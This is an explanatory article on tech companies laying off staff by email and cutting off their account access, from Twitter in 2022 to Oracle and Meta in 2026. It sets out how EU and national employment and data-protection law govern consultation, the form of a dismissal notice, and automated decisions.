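# Layoffs by email, software and account lockout at large technology employers: what European employment and data-protection law requires

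## How a layoff by email and lockout happens, and which laws apply

In a layoff by email and lockout, an employer announces job cuts by electronic message and, at about the same time, removes the workers' access to their accounts, devices or offices. The lockout sometimes comes before the message. American technology companies made the practice familiar. Several of them employ thousands of people in Europe, where an employer usually needs a reason to dismiss someone and must consult staff representatives before making large cuts. Layoffs there are covered by employment law, most of which each country makes for itself, and data-protection law, most of which the EU countries share. The sequence of events in Twitter's job cuts of 3 and 4 November 2022 is unusually well documented because staff in several countries posted about the cuts as they happened.

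### Twitter in November 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) at the end of October 2022, when it had about 7,500 employees. On Thursday 3 November, all staff received a memo signed only "Twitter", which said the company would cut its global workforce the next day. *Here's the memo that Elon Musk's Twitter sent out* (Wagner and Ludlow, 2022) reprints the text. By 9 a.m. Pacific time on Friday, 4 p.m. in London and Dublin, everyone would receive an email headed "Your Role at Twitter". Those keeping their jobs would get it at their Twitter address, and the others at their private one. Twitter also closed its offices, suspended all badges and asked anyone on the way in to go home. It said it was using email because of speed and its "distributed workforce", and closing the offices to protect staff, systems and customer data.

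Twitter staff began to lose access to their accounts before they were told they had been laid off. According to Platformer's *Twitter, cut in half*, this started at about 8 p.m. Pacific on Thursday, 3 a.m. on Friday in London and Dublin, when one director found herself logged out of Gmail. In the BBC's *Twitter staff say layoffs have started after Elon Musk takeover*, Simon Balmain, a senior community manager in the UK, said that about an hour after a company memo, people's laptops began to wipe themselves and their access to email and Slack, the office chat program, disappeared. He saw it happen because he worked Los Angeles hours, and he thought most of his UK colleagues were asleep. Many staff in Dublin found out when they tried to log on and could not, according to a comment piece in The Irish Times. Other employees tweeted similar experiences, according to the University of Liverpool's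 *Twitter job cuts* (2022), an explainer on "digital layoffs".

Twitter's layoff emails differed by country. In a version obtained by the American site Insider and quoted in the BBC's live coverage (McGarvey, Harness et al., 2022), Twitter told staff "Today is your last working day at the company" and promised pay until 2 February 2023. It told Dublin staff that it had made no final decisions, that they could put their views through representatives they would soon elect, and that they would serve their notice period on garden leave, released from work on full pay (The Irish Times, 2022). *Workers in Europe and Africa are fighting back against Twitter layoffs* (Meyer and Walt, 2022) describes a software engineer in Germany, under the alias Tom, who learned on 4 November only that his role "might potentially be impacted" and received his termination letter on 16 November. The same article reports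 that 26 people in Spain got an emailed notice on 6 November.

Twitter adjusted its wording from country to country, but it locked out staff in San Francisco, London and Dublin alike. The Dublin staff were still employed, and officially nothing had been decided, but they had no account to work from. A second email on Sunday 6 November told them that their selection was provisional and that Twitter would pay them through at least 30 days of consultation, the talks with staff representatives that must precede mass dismissals, but their access stayed off. The comment piece in The Irish Times treated this second email as a hurried retreat from outright dismissal. According to the paper's news report, however, Friday's notice already included the "no final decisions" wording, so the retreat was probably smaller than the comment piece suggested.

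Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, recorded 140 job cuts among Twitter's roughly 500 Irish employees. The Irish government received formal notice of the cuts late. In the UK, more than 180 people lost their jobs, according to BEERG's employee-relations newsletter, *Twitter*.

### The practice in 2026

Oracle, the American database and cloud company, carried out very similar layoffs on 31 March 2026. The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) lists affected staff in the United States, India, Canada and Mexico, but in no European country. Emails from "Oracle Leadership" arrived at about 6 a.m. local time, without warning from managers, and that day was the recipients' last at work. The Next Web reported that access ended immediately, but in the email, published by Business Today (2026), Oracle said it would end "soon" and asked staff to promptly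 provide a private address for the remaining paperwork.

Oracle's plan to cut about 150 jobs in Ireland, by contrast, came to light on 29 April through a collective redundancy notification, the formal notice to the state of planned large-scale dismissals. Eurofound's *Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) lists the notification. Another 70 Irish job cuts followed in October, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle to cut another 70 jobs in Ireland in AI cost-cutting push* (2026).

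At 4 a.m. on 20 May 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, emailed about 350 of its 1,800 Irish staff to say that they were "potentially impacted". RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* called these "termination emails", but in law they were closer to Twitter's Dublin notices. Meta notified the Irish enterprise department the same day and, according to The Journal's *Meta to cut up to 350 jobs from Irish workforce*, said that it would pursue collective consultation. NewsX reported that Meta's email to laid-off staff announced the end of their badge and system access, but that report covers Meta's worldwide cuts and does not establish whether the Irish staff lost their accounts that morning. In its 2022 round, Meta did lock out Irish workers who were still employed, "given the amount of access to sensitive information", as Hot Press quoted the company.

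An employer can announce planned layoffs at a meeting instead of by email and lockout. TikTok did this in Dublin in September 2026 and then began the consultation that Irish law requires, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

### Choosing, telling and cutting off

In a layoff of this kind, the employer chooses who will go, tells them, and cuts off their access. These three acts feel like one event to the employee, but different rules apply to each. A company can follow the rules for one act and break those for another, or skip an act altogether. IBTimes UK's *Sudden Lockout, No Warning* reports that on 27 May 2026 a software engineer at the web-design company Webflow could not get into his laptop and had no message to explain it, only a rumour of layoffs. He was on a work permit in a foreign country, which the article does not name.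 That day, he had to ask the chief executive on LinkedIn whether he had lost his job.

| Act | Employment law, mostly national | Data-protection law, mostly the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who goes | Valid reason, fair selection, no discrimination; consultation before large cuts | Limits on which personal data the employer may use, and on decisions by software alone |
| Telling them | Form of the dismissal, length of notice, timing of consultation | Careful handling of private addresses and of the message itself |
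| Cutting off access | Whether the employer may stop someone working, or entering the building, before the contract ends | Duty to keep data secure; the worker's right to a copy of their own data |

Dismissal here means the employer's act of ending an employment contract, whatever the company calls it. A message saying "your role has been impacted" may or may not be a dismissal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including their name and address, performance ratings, login records and emails about them.

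Most of the public argument in 2022 was about the emails and lockouts. Outsiders learned little about how people were selected for layoffs. The BBC repeated a Bloomberg report that Twitter had asked some senior staff to list the people on their teams who should go, but little else became public. Software is also most likely to be used at this stage, since a large employer already holds ratings and activity logs that a program can sort.

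### Regulations, directives and national law

The table's two columns differ in kind because the EU legislates through both regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, with the same text. The GDPR is a regulation and has applied since May 2018. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws, which may go further. Directive 98/59/EC, on collective redundancies, requires employers to consult worker representatives and notify a public authority when dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual reach certain numbers.

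The EU has never adopted general rules on dismissal, which the treaties allow only by unanimous vote of the member governments. EU rules cover particular situations, such as pregnancy, discrimination and the sale of a business, but national law determines whether a dismissal needs a signed letter, how long notice lasts and whether a court can order an employer to take someone back. National law also sets the details of consultation. In Ireland, an employer must consult for at least 30 days before making anyone redundant. In the UK, the minimum rises to 45 days where an employer plans 100 or more redundancies.

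The figures in Eurofound's *Big tech dismissals* (2023) give little support to the idea that countries with stricter dismissal law lose fewer jobs. Microsoft cut 5% of its staff worldwide and 5% in Ireland, but 10% in France, where dismissal is relatively difficult. Google made no redundancies in Austria, Greece or Romania, and Eurofound thought labour law might be part of the reason, along with the work those offices did. National law more reliably affects the steps an employer must follow than the number of people it dismisses.

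In several countries one of those steps involves a works council, a body elected by staff with legal rights to receive information, give its opinion and, on some matters, refuse consent. It is separate from a trade union, although union members often sit on it. In Germany the employer must hear the council before every dismissal, but only if staff have elected one. Twitter's German employees apparently had not. Tom told The Real News Network that the union ver.di was helping his colleagues set one up, probably too late to help them. Ireland and the UK have no equivalent general institution. There a union speaks for staff if the employer recognises one, and otherwise staff elect representatives for the occasion, as Twitter invited its Dublin employees to do.

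The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data and puts duties on whoever decides how to use it, in this case the employer. The employer needs one of six legal grounds for using the data, must collect no more than its purpose requires, must keep it secure and must give workers a copy on request. Member states may add special rules for employment. Each state has an independent data-protection authority that investigates complaints and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Where a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European base normally leads. For many American firms, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. However, if a complaint concerns staff in only one country, that country's authority can handle it. Workers can also go to court themselves and claim compensation.

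The UK left the EU in January 2020 and stopped applying EU law at the end of that year. However, its redundancy rules were already in British statutes, and it kept a version of the GDPR, which Parliament has since amended and a separate UK regulator enforces. Later judgments of the EU's Court of Justice do not bind British courts, although judges may take them into account. The rules for someone dismissed in London therefore still resemble EU law, but the UK can change them on its own.

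### Why an American decision leaves local law in place

Employment in most of the United States is "at will", meaning the employer can end it without warning and for almost any reason. About three quarters of the workforce are employed this way, according to the BBC's live coverage, and dismissal by email with immediate effect fits that system reasonably well. American law does not apply when the same company sends the same email to an employee in Madrid.

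Under the Rome I Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's law governs a contract, an employer and an employee may choose any country's law, or even California's. That choice cannot deprive the employee of the mandatory protections of the country where they habitually work, wherever the head office is and whatever time zone they follow. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. Balmain, for example, kept Los Angeles hours but was a UK employee. The rule matters more as remote work grows. Eurofound cites Meta's statement that 24% of its employees were fully remote in 2022.

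Under the directive on collective redundancies, the local employer's duties apply even if a controlling company made the decision, and the employer cannot use head office's failure to pass on the necessary information as a defence. The GDPR applies to personal data that a company uses in the context of the activities of a European establishment, wherever the computers are. Fortune (2022) listed the GDPR among the rules Musk would have to follow, in connection with advertising and data breaches, but the regulation also covers Twitter's files on its staff.

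These laws don't stop a parent company from deciding to cut jobs, and they do little for workers if nobody invokes them. In Spain, the labour minister promised that Twitter would be no exception, and El Cronista reported a union's argument that multinationals cannot disregard each country's labour law. But according to Meyer and Walt, none of the dismissed Spanish staff had gone to court by the end of November 2022, and a spokesman for the union UGT expected them to "take the compensation, and that's it". In Germany, half a dozen employees went to a union and to the press, and by their account a severance offer followed.

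### Employees and people who work through platforms

Twitter's engineers had employment contracts, and dismissal law protected them. Many people who lose their work when an account closes have no such contract. Uber drivers and Glovo couriers work through digital labour platforms, companies that organise paid work through an app or website and have often treated the people doing it as self-employed. When a platform blocks someone's account, temporarily or permanently, this is usually called deactivation. It resembles a lockout and a dismissal combined, and software often initiates it.

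Employment rights depend on a person's employment status. A self-employed courier generally has no right to notice or redundancy consultation, unless a court finds that the relationship was really employment. The UK also has an intermediate status, "worker", which its Supreme Court applied to Uber drivers in 2021. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday but are not protected against unfair dismissal. The GDPR protects any living person whose data a company uses, whatever their employment status. A ruling about an Uber driver's blocked account can therefore help a software engineer who wants to know how a program rated them, but it has no bearing on the engineer's right to notice.

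The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, restricts the use of software to manage and remove people who work through platforms. It does not cover a salaried engineer at Meta or Oracle merely because the employer is a technology company.

Layoffs also affect contractors' staff. Covalen, for example, employs people in Ireland who work on Meta projects, mainly content moderation, and has announced layoffs of its own. These employees have dismissal rights against Covalen, even if their work ended because of a decision at Meta.

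## What employers, workers and regulators say the law allows

In their emails to staff, Twitter and Meta explained the 2022 lockouts in only a sentence or two. To show how employers read the law, this section also draws on comments by employment lawyers, Uber's reply to a regulator and papers that business federations sent to the EU. The federations were mostly lobbying on the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU employment law with a chapter on workplace software, which the European Commission hoped to propose in early December 2026. Unions and scholars were lobbying on it too, so much of what follows mixes claims about what the law requires with claims about what it should require.

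### The employers' case

Twitter cited security when it closed its offices, and Meta did the same when it cut access to its systems. The fuller argument would be that an engineer who has just learned that she is losing her job can still read customers' data and copy or delete source code. Very few people would abuse this access, but the company cannot know in advance who they are, and Article 32 of the GDPR requires it to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. If it waits until notice runs out, hundreds of people may keep their access for months. The risk begins when the first person hears the news, which would also explain why a company might switch accounts off before the email arrives.

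Employers can also argue that layoffs like these are not unusual. Charlie Thompson, an employment lawyer interviewed by the law firm Stewarts, said the Twitter layoffs were not "a million miles away" from what many redundant employees in the UK go through, and that "countless businesses" make people redundant abruptly and cut off their email. His comments are evidence of common practice, which is a weaker defence than a legal ground.

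Twitter's terms for its Dublin staff imply a further argument, that paid release (garden leave) harms nobody. Workers keep their contract and its protections, and have free time to look for another job. Only the company loses, because it pays for work it does not get. On this view, workers who have lost no money have nothing to claim for, and the lockout only changes how they spend the last weeks of their contract.

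Employers can argue that the first email only opens a redundancy process. Twitter told UK staff that it would inform and consult employee representatives ahead of "potential" redundancies, according to The Independent's *UK Twitter staff given three days to choose representatives*. Staff had from Saturday until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to nominate up to ten colleagues, with an election if more than ten came forward. If the redundancies were only potential, Friday's email dismissed nobody, and formal notice would come at the end of the process, in whatever form national law requires. An employer can also present early email as a courtesy, as Twitter did when it gave speed as a reason for using it.

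Uber has publicly defended how it uses software to suspend drivers. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling from August 2026, gives its response to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's fine over blocked driver accounts. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It said that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a decision to remove a driver permanently. It also said that few people were affected, with 126 drivers in Europe deactivated over low customer ratings in 2021.

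An employer that ranks its engineers with a program could similarly argue that the law on automated decisions doesn't apply, because a manager reads the program's list and decides. Whether that is true depends on the facts at each company, which outsiders can rarely check. The closest thing to a general picture is a survey by the employment law firm Littler (2026), which questioned nearly 500 European executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders in August and September. According to LawFuel's sponsored post on the results, *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), 94% of respondents use AI in HR or employment-law functions. That could include anything from drafting a policy to scoring staff, so the figure is weak evidence of who chooses the people to dismiss. It is more telling that about 28% had made cuts linked to actual or expected use of AI, up from 13%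 a year earlier, and that 36% of employers whose measures affected existing staff reported formal legal challenges.

The business federations argue that new limits on automation would be expensive and would repeat existing rules. Bitkom's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the German digital industry's association, argues article by article that the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and the Platform Work Directive already contain duties on transparency and human oversight, so a fourth law would add paperwork and legal uncertainty without adding protection. Bitkom also thinks a broad law would catch harmless tools, such as the shift-rota programs that large factories have used for decades. BDA's *AI at work* (2026), from Germany's central employers' association, goes further and calls the European Parliament's demands "practically impossible for companies to implement". BDA cites a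 2023 survey in which 85% of German companies named data protection as the biggest obstacle to using AI. The survey measures what companies perceive, which may differ from what the rules cost them. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), which several employers' groups support, describes compliance costs as "already crippling European innovation in AI" but gives no figure for them.

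BusinessEurope (2026), the main employers' federation at EU level, says that employers facing green and digital change "need to act quickly" because delayed restructuring costs money, weakens the company and eventually makes the social consequences worse. If that is right, a long consultation may hurt some of the workers it is supposed to protect. BusinessEurope counts the directive on collective redundancies among four that already give staff a solid say. It concludes that the EU needs no more such directives, but does not ask it to abolish consultation.

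### The workers' and unions' case

Marie Sherlock, then the Irish Labour Party's spokesperson on workers' rights, argued against lockouts in Hot Press' *Twitter and Meta face scrutiny for "ignoring Irish labour laws" with layoffs* (2022). She said the point of the 30 days of consultation under Ireland's Protection of Employment Act 1977 is that "the status quo is retained", and that "employers have no contractual right to lock workers out". Her reasoning is that who should go is one of the main things employers and workers are supposed to discuss during consultation. If some employees get an email and lose their accounts while their colleagues carry on working, the employer has already decided who will go, and the 30 days only delay carrying out that decision.

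In the UK, Mike Clancy, general secretary of Prospect, a union that represents technology workers, called Twitter's consultation "a complete sham" in The Independent. In *Tech workers need unions, just look at Twitter*, Clancy (2022) compared the company with P&O Ferries, which had sacked nearly 800 seafarers earlier that year without consulting anyone, and described Twitter's staff as "Locked out of systems with no notice". He wrote of "potential" breaches of employment law. Prospect (2022) also wrote to the company to seek an urgent meeting on how it would run the consultation. People who had lost their work email would probably have struggled to find candidates, hold an election or argue for keeping a team, because they would normally do all of this on the systems they could no longer open.

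A stronger claim is that blocking a worker's account is in fact a dismissal, whatever the email calls it. When Twitter logged Simon Balmain out, he posted "Looks like I'm unemployed", although the company had not yet consulted anyone in the UK. Engineers and community managers do nearly all of their work inside the employer's systems. Once the employer has locked them out and does not intend to let them back in, the formal letter some weeks later changes nothing about their working life. The argument is harder to make for salaried employees, whose wages continue, than for drivers or couriers, whose income stops when the account is blocked.

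Unions argue that workers cannot contest a software-generated score they cannot see. Suppose a company ranks its engineers partly by the amount of code they submit. An engineer who spent half the year reviewing other people's code would rank low for a bad reason. To show this, she would need to know that the ranking exists, what went into it, how much each item counted, and probably how it treated colleagues doing similar work. Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, a Swedish union lawyer and researcher, writes in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) that employees may not know which inputs the employer feeds into a system, let alone understand the grounds for a particular decision. She regards dismissal by algorithm as incompatible with EU law, and thinks that having a manager merely approve the software's suggestion may not make the decision lawful.

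Workers' representatives, like individual employees, need information. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, says in Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that without it "there can be no genuine opportunities to negotiate". The same article cites a Eurofound finding that software monitors the performance of 19% of workers in the EU, so many workplaces already have the data for ranking employees.

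The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants workers to be able to "challenge and overturn" automated decisions and their representatives to have access to the relevant data. This would go beyond Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision, but does not guarantee that the decision will change. The ETUC says unions are already reporting automated dismissals, though its statement gives no examples or numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), the ETUC asks for a directive that would extend the Platform Work Directive's rules on software to every workplace.

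### Regulators and digital-rights groups

Data-protection authorities have no say over notice or redundancy consultation, but they do examine how an employer reached a decision about a person. In Sterling's report, Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of the Uber drivers that "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income", and that "A computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so large. A review a week after the account closes may correct the mistake, but the driver has already lost a week's earnings. The authority's case against Uber rested on the company blocking drivers without warning or human involvement, and a later appeal procedure does not answer that.

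EDRi, a European network of digital-rights organisations, reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition with a few exceptions. On that reading, a company must fit within an exception before it lets software decide, and workers are protected without having to do anything. If the article were a permission with conditions, a company could automate first and wait to see who objected. In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi expects that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The paper opposes the Digital Omnibus, a set of proposed amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. BDA supports the omnibus and names human oversight among the protections that the GDPR already gives workers. Employers see the omnibus as simplification. In June 2026, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, objected in *Rådet backar från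 förenkling av GDPR-regler* that member states' governments were retreating from that simplification.

EDRi also defends the access request, a person's demand for a copy of their own data, as "a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing". In the Uber case, for example, PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped French drivers seek data about the decisions that affected their work. This eventually led to the Dutch investigation, and there would probably have been no case without the data.

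### Collective rights over software

Some labour-law scholars think these protections rely too heavily on the individual. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) accept that the GDPR's safeguards are indispensable, but point out that a system can satisfy them while setting unreasonable targets or putting excessive pressure on staff. Likewise, in a layoff, the employer may disclose the engineer's score and a manager may review it with care, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. The engineer can challenge her own result, but she cannot, on her own, challenge the choice to rank engineers by submitted code.

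Aloisi and De Stefano want rights that attach to the workplace. In their view, workers and their representatives should know which systems are in use and which criteria shape important decisions. Employers should assess the risks before and during use and be required to suspend harmful systems. They should remain responsible even if they bought the software from someone else. Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to bargain over how such systems are designed and introduced, because a briefing shortly before installation gives staff no real influence. They answer the objection about cost with an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. That is a small sample, and the experiment did not concern layoffs.

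The employers' federations are open to collective agreements. BDA wants them to take precedence over further EU legislation because it believes the two sides of an industry know its needs best. The disagreement is over whether the law should oblige an employer to negotiate. Without such an obligation, staff depend largely on the employer's willingness to do so. Politicians have tried to satisfy both camps. In November 2025 the MEP responsible for the European Parliament's request for a new law promised, in the Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*, both that "no one would be fired by algorithms" and that employers would face no reporting or administrative burdens.

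### The disputed questions

These positions part on seven questions, and on several of them the two sides agree about more than their language suggests.

1. Does the message end the contract? This turns on the words the employer used and on the form that national law requires. "Today is your last working day" is harder to explain as a mere announcement than "potentially impacted".
2. May the employer cut access while the contract is still running? The employers' answer works if a contract entitles the employee only to pay. It is much weaker if the employee also has a right to do the work.
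3. Must consultation come before the message? Nobody denies the duty to consult. They differ over when a plan has become a decision.
4. Which data and criteria may the employer use to choose who goes? Ratings and activity logs usually exist for some other purpose, and a number can look objective while measuring the wrong thing.
5. When is a decision solely automated? Uber and the Dutch authority both say that people should review serious decisions. They disagree about whether anyone did, and a court also has to settle how much a reviewer must do for the review to count.
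6. What must the employer disclose? The worker's own score is the easy part. The formula behind it may be a trade secret, and the scores of colleagues are their personal data.
7. Do the newer laws already apply? On 2 December 2026, the day of the Platform Work Directive's deadline, the Commission was still urging governments to write it into national law "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

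## Whether an email can end an employment contract

An email saying "Your employment ends today" does not end an employment contract in Germany. It does in the UK, although the employer will probably owe the employee money, and it does in the Netherlands unless the employee goes to court. Since a German judgment of 2024, whether the email ends the contract can also depend on where the sender was when they sent it.

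The consequences of a defective dismissal depend on whether it is void or only unfair. A void dismissal has no legal effect, so the contract continues and the employer generally owes wages even though it gave the employee no work. If it still wants her to go, it must start the dismissal process again. An unfair dismissal ends the contract, but the employee can claim compensation, and in some countries a court can order the employer to take her back. The difference matters in severance talks because wages after a void dismissal keep adding up while the two sides argue.

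### Signed paper in Germany

Section 623 of the German Civil Code requires written form for notice of termination and excludes electronic form. GTAI's *Termination of Employment*, a guide from the federal agency that advises foreign investors, rules out email. In *Quick Guide*, the lawyer Hangarter-Sperling (2025) writes that a scan or an electronic signature is not enough either. The employee must receive the original letter, signed in ink.

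The employer must also tell the works council, if there is one, whom it wants to dismiss and why, and give it up to a week to respond. A dismissal without this hearing is void, even if the letter has no defects. The council cannot veto an ordinary dismissal, but its objection can help the employee keep working during a lawsuit. In companies with more than ten employees, the Employment Protection Act also requires a valid reason to dismiss anyone who has worked there for more than six months.

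The Federal Labour Court has recognised an exception to the paper rule in cases arising from a Chicago-based airline's closure of its Frankfurt airport base in 2020. The airline had employed its flight attendants there under US law and dismissed them with notices that had no ink signature. The court accepted one such notice in August 2024 and another, sent by email, in Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 96/24 (B)* (2025).

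The judges treated the form of a notice separately from its content. For form, an employer needs to satisfy only the law of the country where it gives the notice. An email is given where it is sent, because the sender has to know which formalities apply and usually cannot foresee where the recipient will open the message. The airline's HR department was in Chicago and US law required no particular form, so the email was valid notice. The flight attendant argued that section 623 protected her against dismissal and that a choice of American law could not remove that protection. The court held that section 623 was only a rule about form.

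The airline's letter of 29 September 2020 gave 1 October as the end of the contract, but the courts held that the contract ran until 30 April 2021, which satisfied even the longest German notice period, seven months to the end of a month. The attendant claimed €4,951.34 for each month in between, and the court left that claim for a later judgment. The database entry for the 2024 ruling, IPRspr (2024), records the principle that German notice periods are mandatory rules, which an employee keeps even if her contract chooses foreign law.

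This looks like a way around section 623 for American technology companies. Kast and Werschmann, in *Termination Email from the United States to Germany*, a note for the employers' law firm Littler, suggest that a manager who lives and works in the United States could now give notice by email or even by telephone, and that a manager on holiday there perhaps could too. But they say that flying out solely to avoid the German rule would probably be an abuse, a point the court left open. They add that many German contracts promise written notice and refer to section 623, which may bind the employer wherever the email is sent from. An emailed notice also does not start the three-week period for suing, so the employee can challenge it much later. They advise employers to send a signed letter as well.

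The exception therefore removes only the objection that the notice was not on paper. A Berlin engineer would still have her notice period and, in most offices of any size, protection from dismissal without a valid reason. The flight attendant lacked that protection only because the airline stationed no aircraft in Germany. Her base also had no works council.

### Written reasons in France, Italy and Spain

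A French employer must normally invite the employee to a meeting, hear her, and then send a letter giving the reasons for the dismissal. In redundancies of ten or more people within 30 days, consultation with the elected staff committee replaces the individual meeting. Article L. 1232-6 of the Labour Code mentions registered post, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, treats this as a way of proving the date. According to CMS's *Comment notifier la lettre de licenciement ?*, the employer can use another written method if it can prove that it did so. An email might therefore count as the dismissal letter, though it would be a poor choice.

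In a February 2023 case, an employer could not prove that it had sent its dismissal letter. The appeal court upheld the dismissal because it found the employee's unjustified absence established, but the Cour de cassation disagreed. In CMS's reading, the employee had never received the reasons in writing, so her dismissal lacked a "real and serious cause" and was unfair under French law. An email that mentions only a "global reduction" would probably also fail, because the letter has to explain the economic reason and its effect on the employee's own job, and the employer cannot add better reasons in court.

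The contract still ends. According to the trade magazine Industrie Hôtelière, even an oral dismissal breaks the contract and starts the notice period, for which the employer must pay. The employee can then claim damages, but reinstatement is rare unless a special ground, such as discrimination, makes the dismissal void.

The text of Italian law looks stricter. Article 2 of Law 604 of 1966 requires the employer to give notice in writing, with reasons, and a dismissal that is not in writing is ineffective, so it does not end the contract. *Ordinanza 17089/2026* (2026), from the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court, concerned a case in which the first court had ordered a company to reinstate a worker after an oral dismissal. However, the statute does not define writing, and Italian judges have gradually accepted almost any text that the worker can be shown to have received. On 11 May 2026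 the Corte di Cassazione held that ordinary email satisfies the rule. According to the law-firm summary *Validity of Dismissal via E-mail* (2026), the employer must prove that the message arrived, for example through a reply or a read receipt.

Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to WhatsApp. *È legittimo il licenziamento comunicato tramite whatsapp* (Aiello, 2025) discusses two cases, from Naples North and Catania, in which the workers had received a copy of the form that an employer files with the public job centre when a contract ends. The form named the parties, the reason and the date, and the courts held that this was enough. The Naples North court also treated the workers' lawsuit as proof that they knew of the dismissal. This is sensible, but it puts a worker who challenges the form of a message in an awkward position, because the challenge helps prove that the message arrived.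 In a La Spezia case reported in *Licenziato su WhatsApp, le spunte blu lo incastrano* (Limoncelli, 2026), the app's blue ticks and the worker's reply proved receipt, and the judge refused to reinstate him.

Spain also requires a letter. For a redundancy, article 53 of the Workers' Statute requires the employer to state the cause and give 15 days' notice. As the judge Buendía Jiménez explains, the employer must also make 20 days' pay per year of service available when it hands over the letter. Companies often litigate over how much the letter must explain. In *STS 4544/2024* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a letter gave a sufficient economic cause, although, according to Fraternidad's *El Tribunal Supremo reitera doctrina sobre los requisitos*, courts had found similar letters from companies in the same group inadequate.

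*El despido verbal*, by Muria López, explains that a dismissal without written notice was void under Spain's 1980 statute. Since a 1994 reform, it has generally been only unfair. *El despido por correo electrónico y la validez del medio digital*, by Toscani Giménez (2023), warns employees not to ignore an irregular dismissal, because even an oral one takes effect and becomes final if the employee does not challenge it within 20 working days. He considers email a perfectly good way to dismiss someone if it contains the reasons and the date. He is extending a Canary Islands ruling about the end of a temporary contract, where the formalities of dismissal did not apply.

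### Permission in the Netherlands, procedure in Ireland and the UK

To make someone redundant, a Dutch employer first needs the employee's written consent or permission from the UWV, the state employee insurance agency. An employee who consents can withdraw that consent within 14 days. For most reasons personal to the employee, such as poor performance, the employer must ask a court to end the contract. Notice without consent or permission stands unless a court annuls it at the employee's request, which restores the contract and the wages. The employee can claim compensation instead.

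These rules can also apply to an employer outside the Netherlands. In March 2026 the German Federal Labour Court decided the case of a man who worked permanently from his home in the Netherlands. A standard clause in his contract specified German law without mentioning the mandatory protections of the country where he worked. According to Loschelder's *BAG* (2026), the court held the clause invalid and applied Dutch law, under which two redundancy notices were ineffective. A technology company with remote staff may therefore have to follow the dismissal rules of a country where it has no office.

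Ireland and the UK have no comparable rule on form. An employer can dismiss someone by email, and can dismiss someone on the spot in a conversation. The law protects employees through rules on notice and fair procedure. An Irish employee with six years' service has a statutory right to four weeks' notice, and a British employee has a right to six weeks. For redundancy, Irish law also requires at least two weeks' written notice for employees with at least two years' service. In both countries a fair redundancy normally involves a warning, a discussion, reasonable selection criteria and a search for other work in the company. An employer that skips all of this can still end the contract, but it will probably lose an unfair dismissal claim.

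In *Geys v Société Générale* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that under English law an employer's breach does not automatically end an employment contract. An employee dismissed without due notice may therefore refuse to accept the breach and treat the contract as continuing. This can be valuable if a bonus or pension date is close, but it rarely saves the job, because courts seldom force an employer to keep someone on.

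### When notice counts as received

Notice has to arrive as well as take the right form, and the date it takes effect can be worth a lot of money. In 2011 an English hospital trust posted a letter giving Sandra Haywood 12 weeks' notice of redundancy while she was on holiday, and she read it on her return. If the notice had started a day earlier, it would have run out before her 50th birthday and she would have received a smaller pension. Her contract did not specify when notice took effect. In *Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v Haywood* (2018), the UK Supreme Court had to choose between the day the post would normally have arrived, the day the letter did arrive, and the day she read it or could reasonably have done so.

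The UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2018) that notice starts when the employee has "either read or had a reasonable opportunity of reading" it (New Zealand Law Society, *UK Supreme Court considers period of notice*). In *Gisda Cyf v Barratt* (2010), the court had applied a similar test to decide when the time limit for an unfair dismissal claim starts. The barrister Sendall points out in *How could you have failed to notice* that the employer could have avoided the dispute by sending its letter earlier or by including a contract term fixing when notice starts.

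German law would probably have given Haywood a worse result. Notice there counts as received once it reaches the recipient's sphere of control and she could normally be expected to look at it, so a letter in her home mailbox usually counts even if she is abroad. Disputes about the date of receipt are common. Loschelder's *BAG zum Zugang einer Kündigung per Einwurf-Einschreiben* (2024) explains that this date determines both the notice period and the deadline for suing.

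An employer might send the notice to a work account after cutting off the employee's access to it. *Haywood* did not concern a blocked inbox, but under its test the notice period has fairly clearly not begun, because the employee has neither read the message nor had a chance to. A contract term that treats an email as received when sent might help the employer, but a court would probably hesitate to apply it if the employer itself had stopped the employee from reading the email. Under the German approach, an account that only the employer can open is hardly within the employee's control.

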